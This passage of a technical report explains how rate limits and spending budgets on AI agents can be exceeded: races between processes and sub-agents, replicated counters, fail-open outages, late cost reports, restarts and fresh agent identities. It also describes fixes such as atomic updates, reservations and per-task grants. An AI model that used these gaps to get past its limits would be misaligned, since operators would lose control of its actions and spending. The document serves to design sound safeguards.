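A formula such as *b* + *r*τ holds only if the limiter's record of past actions is accurate. But two programs may update the record at the same moment, several servers may each keep their own copy, or a restart may erase it. A limiter may also have to admit an action before anyone knows how much of the limit it will use. Any of these can let an agent exceed its limit even though the algorithm is correct.

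### Two processes and one token

Suppose the email agent's bucket holds one token, and the company runs the limiter as two processes that share the stored balance. The agent asks to send two emails at once, and each process handles one request:

| Step | First process | Second process | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | | Reads 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Admits its email and writes 0 | | 0 |
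| 4 | | Admits its email and writes 0 | 0 |

Two emails have gone out for one token, and the balance doesn't show it. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which the steps run. Guan gives a similar example in which two requests both read a counter at 31 and both write 32, although the count should now be 33.

The fault also causes undercounting when the count is well below the limit. If two processes of a fixed-window limiter collided like this on every email, the count would rise by one for every two emails, and the agent would have sent 200 emails by the time the count reached 100. With *m* processes, the total could be 100*m*.

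Many databases can add one to a number in a single indivisible step. This prevents lost counts, but two processes can still both read 99, decide that there is room, and add one, which brings the count to 101. The excess is much smaller than when counts are lost. When the count reaches 100, at most *m* − 1 other processes can already have passed the check, so at most 99 + *m* emails go out.

To remove the excess entirely, the limiter has to check and update the record in one step that no other process can interrupt, known as an atomic operation. Guan describes several ways to do this:

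- A process can lock the record before reading it, so that other processes have to wait.
- With compare-and-set, a process writes the new balance only if the stored balance is still the one it read. The second process's write would then fail at step 4, so it would read the balance again, find 0 and refuse the email.
- Redis can run the whole check and update as one script on the database server, and it runs no other script in the meantime. Guan's own design uses this method.

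A fixed-window limiter can also atomically add one to the count for each request, then admit the request only if the result is at most 100. No two requests in a window get the same result, so only the first 100 pass. Refused requests push the count above 100, but this does no harm because the count resets when the window ends.

Even with atomic updates, a sliding log can merge two emails from the same millisecond into one entry unless it uses random numbers, as Johnston's does. Guan's basic version avoids this if it is set to refuse requests that arrive too close together.

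A race condition is easy to miss in testing. Aravind's test of AgentWall issued 35 calls in a row and could reveal one only if the calls overlapped. An agent that requests several tool calls at once will produce overlaps in normal use.

### Separate copies of the counter

A company may run its limiter on several servers so that emails can still go out if one server fails. If each of *k* servers keeps its own count and allows the full 100, an agent whose requests reach all of them can send 100 × *k* emails, or 400 with four servers. Giving each agent in a fleet a separate limit multiplies the total in the same way, but here the company meant to set only one limit.

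The company could divide the limit and allow 25 emails per server. This keeps the total at 100, but an agent whose requests all reach the same server could send only 25. The company could also route all requests for one key to the same server. Guan notes that a service with sites in many places can count separately at each, because traffic from one internet address normally reaches the same site. But if that site fails after the agent has sent 100 emails, the agent's traffic moves to a site where the count is zero, and it can send another 100.

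A single shared counter makes the limit independent of routing, but the limiter can still admit too many emails if the machine holding the counter fails. Guan's design uses Redis Cluster, which keeps each counter on one machine, the leader, and copies it to others. The leader confirms an update before the copies have received it. Suppose the leader fails just after counting the 100th email, when its copy has a count of only 92. The copy takes over, and the limiter admits eight more emails, for a total of 108.

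A break in the network can cause a larger excess. Suppose the count is 60, out of a daily limit of 100 emails, when the leader loses contact with most of the cluster. The other machines choose a new leader, while the old one still accepts updates from any server that can reach it. Each leader can allow 40 more emails, so the agent can send 140. If the break comes at the start of the day, the total can approach 200.

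During such a break, a system must either refuse some requests or risk answering from out-of-date records. This follows from the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several machines. Guan prefers to keep answering, because losing a few counts is better than dropping all legitimate traffic. That suits a web service, but the company with the email agent would usually prefer to refuse, because a few late emails are easier to fix than 100 extra bad ones.

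A limiter that can't reach its counter can either "fail open", admitting everything until the counter returns, or "fail closed", admitting nothing. If it fails open, an agent sending one email a second would send 600 during a ten-minute outage. Failing open is especially risky if a flood of requests can overload the counter, because the agent could then disable its own limit.

A compromise is to give each server a small allowance for outages, such as five emails. Four servers could then send at most 20 extra. But this allowance must not refill whenever the connection returns, or ten short outages would allow 200 extra emails.

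Some large services update a shared total only from time to time. Guan mentions a system at Databricks, a data-processing company, that reports its counts in batches and allows temporary excesses in return for faster responses. Under steady traffic the excess may be small, but in the worst case this design admits as many actions as separate counters would. If four servers start their counts at zero and the agent sends 100 emails through each before the first report, it sends 400 emails in total.

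### Costs that arrive late

A limiter can't count an email's recipients in advance if the agent writes to a mailing list that only the mail server can expand. It also can't count the tokens a language model call will use, because the total is known only when the call ends. According to *Agent Contracts*, some model providers now report a running count while the model writes, but software still can't reliably stop a call partway and keep the partial answer.

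Suppose a limiter records the cost of each call when it ends, and admits a new call whenever the recorded total is below a budget *B*. Let *n* be the most calls that can run at once and *c* the most that one call can use. When the limiter admits its last call, the recorded total is below *B*. At most *n* calls, including the new one, are then running, and they can add at most *nc* to the total. The final total is therefore less than

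*B* + *nc*.

If a token bucket admits calls while its balance is above zero and charges for each call when it ends, the envelope becomes *b* + *r*τ + *nc*, counting each call's usage when the limiter records it.

Suppose the company gives its agent 100,000 model tokens a day for writing emails, and a single call can use at most 8,000. The agent can use almost 108,000 if it makes one call at a time, and almost 180,000 if it makes ten at once. The possible excess doesn't shrink with the budget, so with a budget of 10,000, ten simultaneous calls could use nearly nine times the intended amount.

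*Agent Contracts* reports an overrun of this kind in one of 50 trials with a team of three research agents. An agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. No trial broke the rule that the agents' budgets must add up to no more than the team's, but that rule limits only how much budget the team hands out, so an agent can still overspend its share.

In *Token Budgets*, Sajjad Khan tested five existing arrangements on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, with a budget of two cents. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three of them limit the number of steps and don't measure money, so their failure is unsurprising. The other two track money but check it only after each call, so they let through one call too many. Khan's limiter, which sets money aside before each call, stayed within the budget every time.

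### Reserving first and refunding later

Before admitting a call, a limiter that uses reservations calculates an upper estimate of the call's cost, *q*. It admits the call only if the recorded total, the amounts reserved for calls in progress and *q* add up to at most the limit, *B*. When the call ends, the limiter records the true cost and releases the rest of the reservation. If the check and the reservation are a single atomic step and no call uses more than its reservation, the total can't exceed *B*, however many calls run at once. Without atomicity, two calls could reserve the same money.

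With a budget of 100,000 and reservations of 8,000, 12 calls can run at once and a 13th has to wait. If the first call ends after using only 2,000, the limiter releases 6,000, leaving 2,000 recorded and 88,000 reserved, so the 13th call fits. The same method works for a mailing list. If the mail server limits list expansion to 40 people, the limiter can reserve 40 of the day's 100 emails and release 25 when the list turns out to have 15 members.

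Reservations make some of the budget temporarily unusable. Khan's default estimator uses the length of the request in bytes, adds a safety margin, and reserves what the paper describes as four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of very high estimates must have raised the mean. An adaptive version reduced the median to 2.1. Counting the text with the provider's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into model tokens, brought the ratio close to one but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

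The effect of overestimating reservations depends on how many calls run at once. If the agent makes one call at a time, each refund arrives before the next reservation, and the limiter stops only when less than one full reservation is left. Khan tested this with a budget of five cents and 40 tasks, using Rig, a framework for building agents. The limiter admitted 22 tasks and refused 18, and the agent spent 4.04 cents. The average task cost about 0.18 cents, but the limiter reserved about 5.6 times that, or roughly one cent, which was slightly more than the 0.96 cents left. The overestimate therefore left only about a fifth of the budget unused. When many calls run at once, each one ties up several times what it will use, so the limiter refuses work that the budget could have covered.

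The limiter also needs a rule for calls that return no result. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the system records each reservation before the call starts. If the outcome is unknown, the system keeps the amount reserved until it establishes what happened, and it doesn't blindly repeat the call. With a limit of 100 emails a day, five messages whose confirmations were lost would continue to take up five places until someone checked the mail server's records. If the limiter released those places early and the messages had gone out, the agent could send 105.

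All of this depends on an estimate that is never below the true cost and an accurate report of the final cost. Some models reason at length before they answer, and the provider may bill for that hidden text even though the cap on output doesn't cover it. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of each call's true cost, and the limiter exceeded its budget in 666 of 1,000 sessions, by 13.9% on average. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the record with the true bill after every three calls reduced this to 593 sessions and an average of 23%. An email limiter would undercount in the same way if the mail server reported a list of 50 people as one recipient.

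### A race between sub-agents

Late charging and a race can occur together when an agent delegates work. In Khan's experiment, three sub-agents share a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent makes one model call, which the program estimates will cost 31 units but which costs 23. In the faulty version, a sub-agent checks that 31 units are available, makes its call, and then records the cost. All three sub-agents check before any of them records a cost, so all three make their calls and together spend 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

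Khan's abstract compares this with three disciplined alternatives, while the full results list four. None exceeded its budget in any run:

| Version | Budget | Sub-agents admitted | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget in Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget in Python, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
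| Budget split three ways in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared budget in Rust, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so the 30 runs are close to one demonstration repeated 30 times, and the contrast between 30 and 0 is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. Khan presents the runs as a demonstration of the mechanism, built to reproduce a pattern from real reports.

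Two of the four zero-overrun results were certain in advance. Three calls at 23 units each can't exceed a budget of 100, even without a safeguard. The last version used a shorter prompt that took one unit per call, so three unguarded calls would have used only 3 of the 60 units. The version that split 60 units gave each sub-agent 20, less than the estimate of 31, and stayed within budget because it refused them all.

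The first two rows are the most informative to compare because they use the same language, budget and prompt. In that comparison, the lock and reservations prevented the overrun but also refused more work than necessary. After the first call ended, 37 units remained, enough for a second reservation of 31, so one of the refused sub-agents could have gone ahead if they had waited and tried again.

The Rust versions that split the budget rely on the Rust compiler, which tracks which part of a program owns each value. In Khan's system, a program won't compile if it tries to copy a budget or to spend a parent agent's original budget after the parent has given it away in shares, so the safeguard doesn't depend on a developer remembering to add a lock. But it covers only one running program. Sharing a budget across several servers would need a separate reservation service, which Khan outlines but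 has not evaluated. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did equally well.

### Limiters that lose their history

Guan's simplest token bucket keeps its records in the program's memory and gives a full bucket to any key without a record. This is reasonable for a new agent, but a restart erases the records, so existing agents get full buckets too. If an agent sends 100 emails at 09:00 and the limiter restarts at 09:05, the agent can immediately send 100 more. A limiter that restarted every hour could admit 2,400 emails in a day.

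Storing the record in a separate database solves this only if the database keeps it long enough. Guan's Redis version deletes a key's record a set time after the last admitted request. If a developer sets that time to one hour under a 24-hour limit, the agent can send 100 emails, wait an hour, and start again with an empty log. A sliding log must keep its record for at least *W* after the last admitted email. With a token bucket, the limiter can safely delete a key's record after *b*/*r* without activity, because the bucket would be full by then.

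A more cautious limiter can treat a missing record as a used-up allowance, so that every new or restarted bucket starts empty. The agent then waits 14.4 minutes to send its first email, and restarts cannot raise its total above *b* + *r*τ. Meta's limiter starts new clients close to their limit for a similar reason. However, a crash then slows down legitimate work.

A limiter that counts actions by agent identity can lose track of earlier actions even when its database works correctly, because a replacement agent has a new key. Suppose a company's software restarts a failed mailing under a new agent identity, and each identity may send 100 emails. The original agent and five replacements can send 600 in total. The replacements may also email the same customers again, since the first agent could have sent most of its emails before it failed.

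*Bounded Autonomy* avoids this by attaching the allowance to the work. Before a task starts, trusted software outside the agent divides it into a fixed set of subtasks. Each subtask can receive its ordinary budget only once, and the software keeps a permanent record of the grant, so a retry, a restart or a new agent identity brings no new allowance. The agent can't add subtasks to get more. The paper's budgets are for model tokens, but a company could grant 100 emails to a mailing the same way.

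A subtask that receives only a single grant may be unable to finish if it fails for a harmless reason, such as a tool timeout. The software therefore sets aside part of the total at the start as a recovery pool. All the subtasks share this pool, nothing refills it, and each recovery attempt counts towards a fixed maximum whether or not it succeeds. With 80 emails for ordinary work and 20 for recovery, the job can never send more than 100, however many times it restarts.

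The researchers tested the system with attacks meant to make agents waste model tokens. With the recovery pool, agents using a Qwen model completed between 55% and 64% of their tasks, depending on the type of attack. Without it, they completed between 21% and 31%. The system as a whole made little difference to success on ordinary tasks, where the Qwen agents completed 76% with or without it. But under the heaviest version of one attack, they completed 43% of their tasks with the system and 57% without it, so tight budgets stopped some work that could have succeeded. Both the grants and the system's limits on calls last for only one run of a task.

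### Reported overruns

*Token Budgets* also documents 63 confirmed real-world incidents in 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. In most of them, users reported that an agent had used far more model tokens or money than they expected. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another reported $235 in four days.

Khan selected GitHub projects for building agents. Each had at least 1,000 stars and either offered some kind of budget setting or had a problem report with runaway costs in the title. Khan then searched the projects' public problem reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". This left 110 entries: the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 requests for new budget features, and five borderline cases. A second person classified the entries independently and mostly agreed, with a kappa of 0.84 (1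 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

These numbers don't measure how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects and reports that mentioned the problem, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble in the same period. The search also missed commercial products that keep their problem reports private. Khan therefore claims only that the failure recurs across independent projects. Khan also reports that no overrun in the catalogue was prevented before a user had paid for it, but this is largely a result of the method, since people rarely report an overrun that a limit stopped in time.

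As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the budget keywords and found possible cases in 12. This makes it less likely that the search terms alone created the pattern. But only one person classified these cases, and Khan read the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63 entries involved.

Khan also sorted the 110 entries in the main catalogue by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries, followed by costs that users couldn't properly see, with 22. Another 12 involved software with no overall budget control, and 11 involved delegation to several agents, the group that inspired the race experiment. The second person agreed with this sorting only moderately (a kappa of 0.44), partly because many incidents had more than one cause. The exact counts are therefore not very reliable, but they suggest that users report retry loops more often than races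 between sub-agents.
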